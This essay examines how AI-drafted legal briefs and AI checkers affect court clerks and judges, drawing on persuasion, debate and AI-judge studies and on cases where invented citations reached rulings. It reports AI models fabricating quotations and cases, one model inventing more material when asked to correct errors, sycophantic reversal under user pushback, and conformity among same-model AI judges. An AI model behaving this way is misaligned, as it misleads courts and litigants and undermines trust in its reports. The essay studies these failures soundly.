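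Most of this advantage seems to come from writing more. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than debaters who had received about eight more hours of coaching. These limits also cut checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

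Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. When a larger share of a persuader's claims were inaccurate, participants were only slightly more likely to feel that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05).

A ruling on briefs differs from these conversations. The participants heard only one side, on policy questions that have no correct answer, from a persuader who could adapt to each reply. They didn't have to give reasons, and no appeal court could review their conclusions. Lawyers also have weeks to write a brief, so an AI system's writing speed gives it no advantage in the finished brief, and page limits restrict both sides. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such a decline is less reassuring in court, because a ruling stays in force even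 after the brief's effect on the judge has faded.

The finding about volume is the most likely to matter to a clerk. If Coldline's lawyer uses AI to add thirty minor factual claims to her brief, their number alone may make her case look stronger, though no one has tested this with legal readers.

### True statements and reading order

A brief can also mislead without a false statement. Coldline's lawyer could write: "On March 3 the manager knew 'something was off' with the compressor. The bakery sent no written notice for 48 days." A reader will probably conclude that the bakery ignored a known defect, because the passage leaves out the technician's reassurance two days later. A citation check can't catch this kind of selection, because both sentences are true and the quotation matches page 112. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) use a mathematical model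 to make the general point that even when every statement in a debate is accurate and the verdict is correct, a debater can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

Anchoring favors the side the clerk reads first, but the side that argues last may also have an advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues had pairs of AI models argue about 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. In one format, the second debater spoke last and could read the first one's argument before replying. The judge favored the second debater by a wide margin in every pairing of models except one.

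The judge was an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the result may not hold for people. The questions also had no right answers, so nobody can say whether the last word led the judge into error. A clerk should still notice which side has the advantage of the last word. In the freezer dispute it is Coldline's lawyer, and a clerk who reads the papers in the order they were filed will read her account both first and last.

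In the same experiment, the judge chose the same answer about 86% of the time when different models debated the same question in this format or swapped sides. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a good deal, but it could also mean that one side of many questions was easier to defend.

### Law students who read with AI

Four law professors at the University of Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, predicted that readers who use AI to get through legal sources would understand them less well. They ran a randomized trial with about 100 second- and third-year students. The students read five sources on an unfamiliar topic, legal restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands, and had 75 minutes to write a memo explaining the rule. Half used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions to check its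 output against the sources. Then, without AI, all the students took a short multiple-choice test and wrote a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

The students who had used AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and finished sooner. They also did better on the second memo, when they no longer had access to AI. Schwarcz said in an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that this later advantage disappears after controlling for the quality of the first memo. He infers that AI helped the students understand the rule and that they retained this understanding.

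A reader of *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that the students without AI may have run out of time to read. The reply, evidently from Schwarcz, was that the sources came to only 12 pages and that these students took 69.46 minutes on average, which he reads as a sign that the 75 minutes allowed were enough. But an average so close to the limit would also be expected if many students worked until they had to stop, and he acknowledged that some would have done better with more time. The objection makes the result more relevant to busy courts, because their clerks also run out of time.

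Revision went less well. Students often improved weak memos with Gemini but sometimes made strong ones worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a post by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, quotes the study's description of "a modest deterioration" in many cases. Schwarcz's explanation, which he calls speculation, is that the students, tired near the end of a three-hour session, deferred to Gemini and overlooked small changes that blurred their meaning.

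The trial measured the quality of memos, not how often students caught a wrong statement, so it gives no rate of over-reliance. The researchers also chose a short, neutral packet of sources, and a good AI summary of such a packet is a useful guide to it. A brief is written to persuade, and the trial doesn't show that reading one first would improve a clerk's understanding in the same way.

### Remedies

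The most direct remedy for anchoring is to make a provisional decision before reading the AI text. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this in an online experiment where people chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI system's suggestion. Others had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

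Recording a first answer does not always prevent over-reliance, however. Everyone in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues recorded one, but on average they still moved toward the system's wrong answers. No group skipped this step, so the results don't show whether it helped. Many of the first answers were also little more than guesses, which are easy to give up.

A clerk can't fully apply this remedy to the briefs, because the court doesn't know what the dispute is about until somebody has read them. But before reading either side's account of pages 110 to 116 of the transcript, the clerk could read the pages themselves and write down when the manager seems to have learned of the defect. The judge could do something similar by reading the briefs before an AI-written memo, though both steps take time.

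Similarly, pauses help only if the reader uses them to look for contrary evidence. The freelancers had 20 minutes per question, but often became more confident in a wrong answer during that time. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports Schwarcz's advice to limit AI use under tight deadlines and when tired. This advice is sensible for a lawyer who can plan the work, but a court usually turns to AI because it is short of time.

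Another common proposal is to have the AI system explain its answer. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* reviews experiments and argues that explanations seldom help a person working with an AI system do better than either would alone. It contends that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. For example, a clerk can check a linked quotation from page 112 of a transcript in seconds, but would have to read the entire transcript to check the claim that "the testimony as a whole shows that the manager knew."

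Suggesting what to check doesn't necessarily help either. Half of Recchia and colleagues' freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. These freelancers were no more accurate than the others, and no better at catching GPT-4's mistakes. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Showing people arguments for both answers worked somewhat better. In the first experiment, half the participants read a short AI-written case for each side before questioning the system. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, but they were more often right when the system was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs confirming. The result is encouraging for courts, where opposing briefs already argue both sides. An AI-written bench memo that recommends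 one outcome could lose that benefit unless it also gives the best argument for the other outcome.

### Expertise, and what is known about judges

Expertise should help most when it gives the reader an independent source of knowledge. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI system, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI system was stronger. A clerk who has handled many warranty cases may be stronger than the AI system on *Brandt* but weaker on how a compressor fails.

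General legal experience is a weaker protection. Among the freelancers, it had no detectable relationship with the probability they gave to the right answers, although only about half the questions were about law. Skill also doesn't ensure that AI improves a person's work, as the strong students in Minnesota found when they revised. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, reports an earlier trial with GPT-4 in which the least skilled students gained the most, where AI improved quality at all. Both trials tested the writing of legal analysis, which is a different skill from catching errors in somebody else's.

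No study found so far has measured how often judges accept wrong AI output, with or without time pressure. Surveys of judges cover which AI tools they use but don't measure how well they check the output. Researchers did, however, test anchoring on judges long before generative AI. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) gave American federal magistrate judges a description of a serious injury and asked how much they would award. Some first had to rule on a motion to dismiss on the ground that the claim was worth less than the $75,000 needed to bring it in federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 for the rest. The motion had no merit, but the low figure in it still affected their awards.

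## Using another AI system to check the arguments

A clerk who has no time to check two AI-drafted briefs can give them to another AI system. The clerk might ask it to flag doubtful citations, criticize each brief, or recommend which side should win. The table shows what each kind of answer could look like in the freezer dispute and how much work it leaves for the clerk.

| Job | Possible answer | What the clerk still has to verify |
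|---|---|---|
| Flag doubtful citations | "No case called *Fenn v. Talbot* begins on the cited page." | Each flag, by looking up the source, and a sample of the citations without flags |
| Criticize each brief | "The bakery's quotation from *Brandt* leaves out the condition that follows it." | The passage itself, whether the criticism matters, and whether the system missed a bigger problem |
| Recommend a winner | "Deny the motion, because the date of discovery is in genuine dispute." | The facts, the law and the reasoning |

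A clerk can check a flag or a specific criticism by opening a page, but would have to work through the whole motion to check a recommendation.

An AI critic may have an advantage over both lawyers because it has no client. If the court gave it the full record, it could point out the service log, whichever side the log hurts. However, no study found so far has tested this on such a large record.

### A correction without the source

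In May 2026, Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. of the federal court for the Western District of Louisiana fined a lawyer named Wilkins $1,000 in *Brooks v. Lowe's Home Centers*. Wilkins had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to generate a brief. A law clerk who reviewed the draft found invented quotations, and Wilkins told Claude about the errors and relied on it to correct them. Claude's new version contained more invented material, and Wilkins filed it without reviewing it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* includes extracts from the order.

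The human check found the faulty text, but Wilkins then replaced it with text that nobody had checked. Nothing in the judge's account suggests that Wilkins gave Claude the decisions. Without them, a language model can only generate wording that seems likely, which is how the false quotations arose. Telling the model that a quotation is wrong doesn't give it the correct wording.

A model asked whether a quotation is genuine faces the same limit. Without the decision, it can only judge whether the quotation sounds like something the court would write, and invented quotations usually do. Repeating such a review adds little, even with more tools. Feldman's brief in *Flycatcher* had been through three rounds. A model that has the decision can compare the quotation with the text, but it may still misjudge whether the page supports the claim, as the models in Verma's test often did.

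In April, Lowe's had asked the court to extend the sanctions inquiry to the entire firm, which it accused of an "unchecked habit" of misstating the law, according to Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing ‘Systemic Issues’* (2026). The accusation came from an opponent, but a clerk who believed it would have more reason to suspect the firm's next brief and would be less reassured by a clean report from an AI checker.

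### What a clean report is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how far a clean report should lower that suspicion. Let π be the probability, before the check, that a brief contains a false citation. Let m be the chance that the checker misses it, and g the chance that a brief with no false citations gets a clean report. Then

P(false citation | clean report) = πm / (πm + (1 − π)g)

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 briefs contain exactly one false citation, that the checker misses it 20% of the time, and that it gives 90% of the sound briefs a clean report. If the checker's misses don't depend on how the error arose, 40 faulty briefs and 720 sound ones get clean reports. A clean report lowers the chance of a false citation from 20% to 40/760, or about 5%. If half of a firm's briefs contained a false citation, the same report would lower the chance from 50% to only 18%.

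The drafting system and the checker may also make the same mistakes. Both may run on the same model, have learned the same misquotation from their training data, or search a database that lacks the decision overruling *Pell*. Suppose the checker always accepts half of the false citations because it shares the flaw that produced them, and still misses 20% of the rest. Then 120 faulty briefs get clean reports, and a brief with a clean report has a 120/840, or about 14%, chance of containing a false citation.

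The next table extends the calculation to a second checker. It assumes that both checkers accept the same shared errors and that their other mistakes are independent.

| Share of false citations that the checkers always accept | Chance of a false citation after one clean report | After two clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 14.3% | 13.8% |

The second report is very useful if the two systems make errors independently, but almost useless if they share half of their errors. In that case, the clerk would do better to open a few of the sources.

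The assumed 90% is also generous for a model that judges whether each cited page supports each claim. If false alarms were independent, a sound brief with 40 citations would get a clean report only about once in 500 times at the false-alarm rate Verma measured on briefs for GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning. A narrow check such as a database lookup is more likely to give a sound brief a clean report. It is also less likely to repeat the drafting system's mistakes, because it doesn't rely on a model's memory.

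Nobody seems to have measured how often AI drafters and AI checkers share errors. Liu and colleagues tested their checkers on altered human-written passages, as did Verma. Debate experiments by Carro and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. The researchers instructed about half of the AI judges on each panel to hold a false belief about the topic, had all the judges read a debate, and then let them discuss it. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% on seven-judge panels that used five different models. On seven-judge panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 51% to 48%, a change small enough to be chance.

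When panels of three AI judges running the same model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The judge in the minority changed its answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. A clerk who asks several copies of one model to agree on an answer may therefore get a unanimous answer that reflects conformity more than checking. Panels that mixed different models also had more varied instructions, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference between the two kinds of panel.

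### When criticism helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether criticism from one AI system helps another spot wrong answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution and defended it. A critic running on the same model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then read the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct.

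A judge who heard both the proposer and the critic made better decisions than one who heard only the proposer in three of the five pairs of models. The improvement was 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. In those three pairs, the judge also accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account that adds mathematics problems, reports improvement in five of eight pairs.

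Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked what it was told. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. For example, without a critic, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct decisions that the researchers reviewed, compared with only 16% to 31% when it had one. Similarly, a busy clerk could easily repeat an AI system's criticism of Coldline's brief without checking page 112.

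Longer exchanges added almost nothing. In the three pairs that improved, 94% to 99% of decisions were the same whether judges saw only the opening statements or also saw rebuttals. If this holds for briefs, a clerk could ask for one independent criticism of each and skip the replies. But the study tested only five pairs of models, and the researchers don't claim that the result extends to subjects where software can't verify the answer.

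Carro and colleagues got mixed results when AI models judged the same kind of debates that their human participants had read. When not instructed to hold a belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, just short of statistical significance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change.

In *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026) had AI advocates debate contract tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks with known answers. Adding an AI judge made the answers more accurate than the advocates' answers alone in all three set-ups, each using copies of a single model.

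These results are compatible because the researchers compared different things. Johnson and colleagues measured what a judge adds to a debate, so their result doesn't show that a debate beats asking one model directly. Elasky and colleagues compared a judge who heard a critic with one who heard only the proposer. Carro and colleagues compared each judge's answers before and after the debate. Their human participants began at about 50% accuracy, but their large commercial models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could correct fewer of the models' answers and make more of them wrong.

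The judges also differed in what they could check. A critic of a computer program can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through that input. Carro and colleagues' AI judges had only the arguments and their own knowledge. In the freezer dispute, a judge can similarly catch the trimmed quotation by reading page 209 of *Brandt*, but no page settles whether the manager discovered a defect on March 3.

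### How the choice of advocate changes an AI judge's decision

Contested legal questions have no agreed answer, so *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how much an AI judge's decision depends on who argues each side. Suttle is a lawyer at Maynooth University, and Lillis is a computer scientist at University College Dublin.

The researchers chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The dissents showed that competent judges could disagree about the outcome. Four AI models of differing skill acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. In each trial, the researchers randomly drew a case and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and asked an AI judge which party should win. They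 ran about 24,000 trials with 20 AI judges, several of which were the same model with different reasoning settings.

The random draw separates advocacy from merit. Suppose that one party in a case has much the stronger legal position. Over many trials, each advocate argues for that party about equally often, so the advantage cancels out. If the judge ignored the quality of the arguments, each advocate would win about half the time. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of the n trials between them, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as

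|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

An advocate who wins 75 trials out of 100 gives a score of 0.25, which is the distance from an even split.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairings, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, with the highest rate when the open model DeepSeek was the judge. When the large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were the judges, the stronger advocate won about 60% to 63% of the time on average and 66% to 79% in the most unequal pairings.

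The averages slightly overstate the effect because the formula counts departures from 50% in either direction. Most pairs of advocates met about 100 times in each version of the experiment, so a judge that ignored the advocates would still appear, by chance, to favor one of them about 54% of the time. Every judge's result was still statistically significant.

A judge should be somewhat open to persuasion, because otherwise there would be no point in hearing the parties. If the bakery's lawyer cites page 114 and a weaker lawyer would have missed it, that citation should influence a good judge. But a judge should not favor the more fluent writer when both make the same points.

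Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these two effects by having a model argue against itself. One copy received a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case, and the other didn't. The copy with the summary won between 51% and 68% of the decisions in all eight match-ups, so legal content made some difference, though mostly a small one.

The AI judges also seem to have responded to qualities that lawyers may not value. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, barely more than chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did, but the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, and neither graduate ranked it lowest.

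A low persuadability score doesn't prove that an AI judge is independent. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning, had one of the lowest scores. Yet reversing the order of the same two arguments changed its decision 58% of the time, which suggests it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones.

The large commercial models changed their decisions in 11% to 18% of trials when the order of the arguments was reversed. Some of these changes may be random. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided the cases without any arguments, it departed from its usual answer in 8% to 11% of runs, so its 11% rate of changed decisions is weak evidence that order mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its usual answer in only 3% to 5% of runs without arguments, but changed its decision in 16% to 18% of trials when the order was reversed. A clerk who wants a recommendation can run the request with the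 arguments in both orders. If the answer changes, the clerk should give it little weight, though an answer that stays the same may still be wrong.

Arguing with the system can also change its answer. In another test, Suttle and Lillis gave each model only an argument against the conclusion it had reached on the facts alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% to 18% of these trials, but in 55% to 66% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its decision. GPT-5.1 showed no such increase. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's increase to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. If a clerk receives a recommendation for Coldline and replies with the bakery's objection, the system may therefore change its recommendation more because the objection came as a reply than because of its content.

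The experiment simplified a contested motion. The AI judges received a short agreed summary of the facts, with no record or cited cases to open. The advocates had instructions to argue honestly, so the results don't show how an AI judge would handle *Fenn v. Talbot*. Suttle and Lillis didn't test human judges, who may be more or less persuadable, and they don't claim to know how persuadable a judge should be.

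Their result matters even when a person makes the final decision. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle warns that a model used for research and case analysis "is shaping the decisions that human decision-makers make", especially under time pressure. He adds that a highly persuadable decision-maker, human or artificial, favors parties who can afford the best advocates. If an AI-written bench memo leans toward the better-drafted brief, it gives the judge advice that favors those parties but appears neutral.

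In June 2026, the British government announced AI assistants for research and case analysis in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. According to the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, they will first be piloted in "highly controlled environments". The pilots could include the tests that Suttle and Lillis used, giving each assistant the same case several times while varying the strength of each side's advocate and the order of the arguments.

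## Rulings that adopted false material, and the rules that followed

If neither side's lawyers nor the clerk catch a false citation, it can end up in a ruling. Readers are then less likely to question it because they expect the court to have checked the ruling. Documents from several recent cases show how this happened, or nearly happened, and who noticed.

### A special master who was nearly persuaded

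*Lacey v. State Farm* was an insurance dispute in a federal court in California. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle part of the case on its behalf. He had to decide whether State Farm could withhold certain documents as privileged, and in April 2025 both sides sent him extra briefs on the question.

The plaintiff's ten-page brief quoted a passage from *National Steel Products*, a real California decision. According to the quotation, an insurer's internal memoranda are not privileged unless a lawyer wrote or ordered them for legal advice. This strongly supported the plaintiff, so Wilner opened the decision on Westlaw to read more, but the passage wasn't in it. In his 2025 sanctions order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, he wrote that the brief's authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him,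 and that he had almost put the false material into one of his orders.

A lawyer at one of the plaintiff's two law firms had used AI tools to produce an outline. He sent it to the other firm without mentioning AI, and the lawyers there copied the research into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist.

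Wilner first emailed the lawyers about two authorities he couldn't confirm. Later that day they sent a revised brief without those two, and an associate thanked him for catching them. The revised brief still contained about half a dozen AI errors. Wilner discovered those errors, and the use of AI, only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves and they submitted sworn statements and the original outline.

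Wilner had told the lawyers exactly what to delete by naming the two bad citations. A decision-maker who finds a false citation could instead ask for a copy of every cited decision, with the supporting passage marked. The lawyers would then have to open each decision, and the clerk could see whether they had.

Because the two sides filed at the same time, State Farm's lawyers could not have used their own brief to point out the errors. The plaintiff's lawyers argued that State Farm had therefore suffered no harm. Wilner gave this argument no weight because he wanted to deter other lawyers. Courts normally count on each side to catch the other's errors. Simultaneous filing removes that check, so whoever reads the briefs has reason to look up more of the citations.

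Wilner also observed that the invented material came close to describing the law correctly, so someone who knew the subject might have found nothing odd in it. He caught the false quotation because he was curious enough to read the case. A reader who was persuaded but not curious would have had no reason to look it up.

### Why proposed orders are a weak point

Wilner was writing his own order, but in many American courts the judge announces a decision and asks one of the lawyers to write it up. The U.S. Supreme Court warned about this practice long before AI, in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). The trial judge had decided that a city discriminated against Phyllis Anderson when it filled a job, and had asked her lawyer to draft the findings of fact. The Supreme Court criticized judges who adopt a winning party's findings word for word, because a lawyer who already knows the result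 may exaggerate. But it let the findings stand, holding that even findings a judge copies verbatim are the court's own and that an appeals court may set them aside only if they are clearly wrong.

The warning concerned lawyers who overstate their case on purpose. A lawyer who drafts with AI can also give the judge false material without knowing it, and the people who might catch it have little reason to look. Suppose the judge in the freezer dispute denies summary judgment at the hearing and asks the bakery's lawyer to write the order. The lawyer's draft cites *Fenn v. Talbot*, an invented case. Coldline's lawyer has already lost the motion and reads the draft mainly to make sure it doesn't go further than the judge did. The judge sees that the draft matches the ruling announced at the hearing and signs it, which puts the invented case in a court order.

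Something similar seems to have happened in Georgia. Nimat Shahid had moved to Texas after separating from her husband, Sufyan Esaam. He filed for divorce and notified her by publication, a method for people whose whereabouts are unknown, and the court granted the divorce in July 2022. She later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he hadn't made a reasonable effort to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that cited two nonexistent cases.

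Shahid pointed this out on appeal. Judge Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, noted that the order appeared to come from the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. The Georgia Court of Appeals made no finding about who had put the cases in the order, and could only speculate that AI was involved. Lynch's appeal brief didn't respond to the accusation. Of its 15 citations, 11 were invented or irrelevant to the claims they were cited for. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to support her request that Shahid pay her fees.

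The husband could point out that nobody had supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law, but Watkins held that the two false cases rebutted this presumption. The court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allowed.

### From a Reddit article to a court order

In *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026), the California Court of Appeal traced an invented case through more steps. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog, Kyra, who lived with his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz. Munoz's friend, a paralegal, had sent her a Reddit article about pet custody by the blogger Sassafras Patterdale. The article described the invented case, *Marriage of Twigg*, as a "watershed" California Supreme Court decision on the emotional well-being of the parties. The volume and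 page given for *Twigg* belong to a criminal case.

Munoz cited *Twigg* in a sworn declaration. Her cousin Roxanne Bonar, a lawyer who represented her for free, cited *Twigg* and a second case, *Marriage of Teegarden*, in a letter to Torres's lawyer. There is a real decision called *Marriage of Teegarden*, but it has a different date and citation and concerns financial support for a sick husband. Torres's reply to the declaration did not mention that *Twigg* was invented.

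After a hearing in September 2024, the court commissioner who was acting as judge refused Torres's request and told his lawyer to write up the ruling. The lawyer's draft cited both cases, and the commissioner approved it as matching what she had said. Nobody recorded the hearing, so it is unclear whether anyone discussed the cases.

Torres appealed, and Bonar cited both cases again. When Torres's lawyer finally told the appeals court that they were invented, Bonar insisted they were real and accused him of failing to do basic research. She added a false decision date for *Twigg* and false references to two more series of reports. She did not admit that *Twigg* was invented until the court ordered her to produce a copy. She later conceded that some of the false details might have come from AI tools.

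Bonar said she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were in the trial court's official record. This explanation may be self-serving, since she had cited both cases herself before the court did. But many lawyers would make the same assumption about a citation they found in a signed order. In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon (2026) uses the title phrase to describe how invented cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents.

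The California Court of Appeal held that the commissioner had abused her discretion by relying on invented cases, but it left her order in place because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and raised no objection before she signed. The court fined Bonar $5,000. It added that a judge might have reached the same result using real law.

The two appeals came out differently mainly because of who had drafted each order. Shahid challenged an order apparently drafted by the other side, while Torres challenged one drafted by his own lawyer. The California rule gives lawyers a strong reason to check what they submit, but it doesn't make rulings more accurate when lawyers don't check, and the order about Kyra still stands even though no real case supports it.

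The San Diego case also differs from the situation that concerned the Supreme Court in *Anderson*, because the losing side drafted the order. Torres's lawyer had no motive to strengthen his opponent's case, but copied the false citations anyway.

Both errors would have been easy to catch. Each order relied on only two cases, and none of the four existed as cited, so looking up any one of them would have revealed a problem. A clerk may have to choose which citations to check in a brief with 60, but can usually check all of them in a short proposed order. Doing so is probably among the easiest protections available to a court.

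### Drafts written inside chambers

False material can also come from the court's own staff. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings within weeks of each other. That October, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, released letters in which both judges explained what had gone wrong.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. About three weeks later, a defense lawyer wrote to tell him that the opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. According to a letter from Neals, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone, and someone had released the draft before his chambers finished its usual review, which includes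 a citation check.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools. His order named plaintiffs who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. Lawyers for the state pointed out the errors within days, and he replaced the order. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it. This draft, too, had reached the public docket before the usual review.

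These letters are the judges' own accounts, and nobody outside their chambers appears to have verified them. If they are accurate, the step that should have stopped an unchecked draft from leaving chambers failed in both cases. Neither case would then show that a citation check missed AI errors, because no check took place.

In both cases the losing side found the errors. This is more encouraging than the appeals in which winning lawyers overlooked their opponents' invented cases, and it makes sense, since a lawyer who has just lost has a strong reason to look for mistakes in the ruling. But this check comes late, because the parties can't see what a clerk or an AI system has added to a ruling until it is public. The losing side may also find a challenge too expensive, or miss a subtler error, such as a real case that doesn't support the judge's point.

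### What a count of incidents can show

The most widely cited tally of these errors is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France. It collects decisions from many countries in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Most entries involve false citations. Williams reports more than 2,293 incidents in 2026, although the figure in the same paper's abstract is "more than 1,500 cases", perhaps because the total grew quickly while he was writing.

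The database shows that the problem is widespread, and it is useful for finding cases. It can't show how often courts miss false material, because it includes an error only after somebody has caught it and a court has written about it. Suppose each entry stood for one faulty filing. The 2,293 entries would then imply about 2,550 such filings in total if courts detected and reported 90% of them, or almost 23,000 if they detected and reported 10%.

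We also can't calculate an error rate from the total, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI over the same period. A rising count could mean that lawyers are making more mistakes, that judges are checking more carefully, or that judges are more willing to identify the problem in a published decision.

Estimating missed errors would require a different method, such as checking every citation in a random sample of rulings, including ones that nobody had complained about. The audit of default judgments in Los Angeles used this method to look for missing legal requirements and found defects the court had not caught. No comparable audit of citations in contested rulings has turned up.

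### What the new rules require a person to check

Courts have responded with new rules, policies and guidance. New York's statewide rule, Part 161, covers lawyers and people who represent themselves, and includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. A separate interim policy binds the state's judges and court employees. The federal judiciary issued its own interim guidance on July 31, 2025, about a week after Neals withdrew his opinion. Senior judges in England and Wales first published guidance for judicial office holders in December 2023 and revised it in October 2025.

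| Rule or policy | Who it applies to | What a person must check |
|---|---|---|
| New York's model rule under Part 161 | Anyone filing before a judge who has adopted it | The whole AI-assisted filing, to ensure that no cases, statutes or other material are fabricated |
| New York's interim policy and related recommendations | Judges and court employees | AI output, before a judge relies on it |
| Federal interim guidance | Federal judges and their staff | All content that an AI system has generated |
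| Judge Neals's written policy | His clerks and interns | No AI output, because the policy bans AI from legal research and drafting. The ordinary citation check still applies |
| Judge Wingate's new procedure | His clerks | A second clerk reviews every draft, and printed copies of the cited cases accompany the final version |
| Guidance for England and Wales | Judges, tribunal members and their staff | Any information from an AI tool before using it. Judges must also read the underlying documents |
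| *Torres Campos v. Munoz* | California courts and the parties before them | Every citation in an order, for whether it is genuine and whether it supports the claim |

According to Williams, New York's policy for judges and court staff classes general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may produce incorrect or fabricated citations. A technology division of the court system decides which tools staff may use, but it approves them only as technically safe, not as good at any particular legal task. All employees must take AI training. The advisory committee behind the policy says that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. The court system keeps the prompts of judges and staff as auditable records, which could help show how an error got into a draft.

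The federal guidance is less specific. It warns against delegating decisions to AI, holds users responsible for the work they do with it, recommends that they consider whether to disclose its use, and encourages each court to write its own policy. The guidance for England and Wales also makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name. It suggests that judges ask lawyers to confirm they have verified AI research, and ask people without lawyers what checks they have made. It lists warning signs, such as unfamiliar cases and American spelling. Judges who rely on these signs will catch only careless filings, and American spelling doesn't help identify AI use in an American court.

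Wingate's procedure is the most concrete. If a clerk has to attach a printed copy of each case, an invented case stands out because there is nothing to print. But attaching a copy doesn't ensure that anyone reads it, so the second clerk still has to compare the cited page with the sentence in the draft.

Most of the duties on judges and staff apply to AI output that they generate themselves, and are poorly suited to text submitted by the parties. A clerk who never uses AI could comply with the federal guidance and still copy *Fenn v. Talbot* from a proposed order. The San Diego case was partly a failure of this kind. Figueroa, who reported on it for *The San Diego Union-Tribune*, quotes a warning to judicial officers and court staff who do not use AI.

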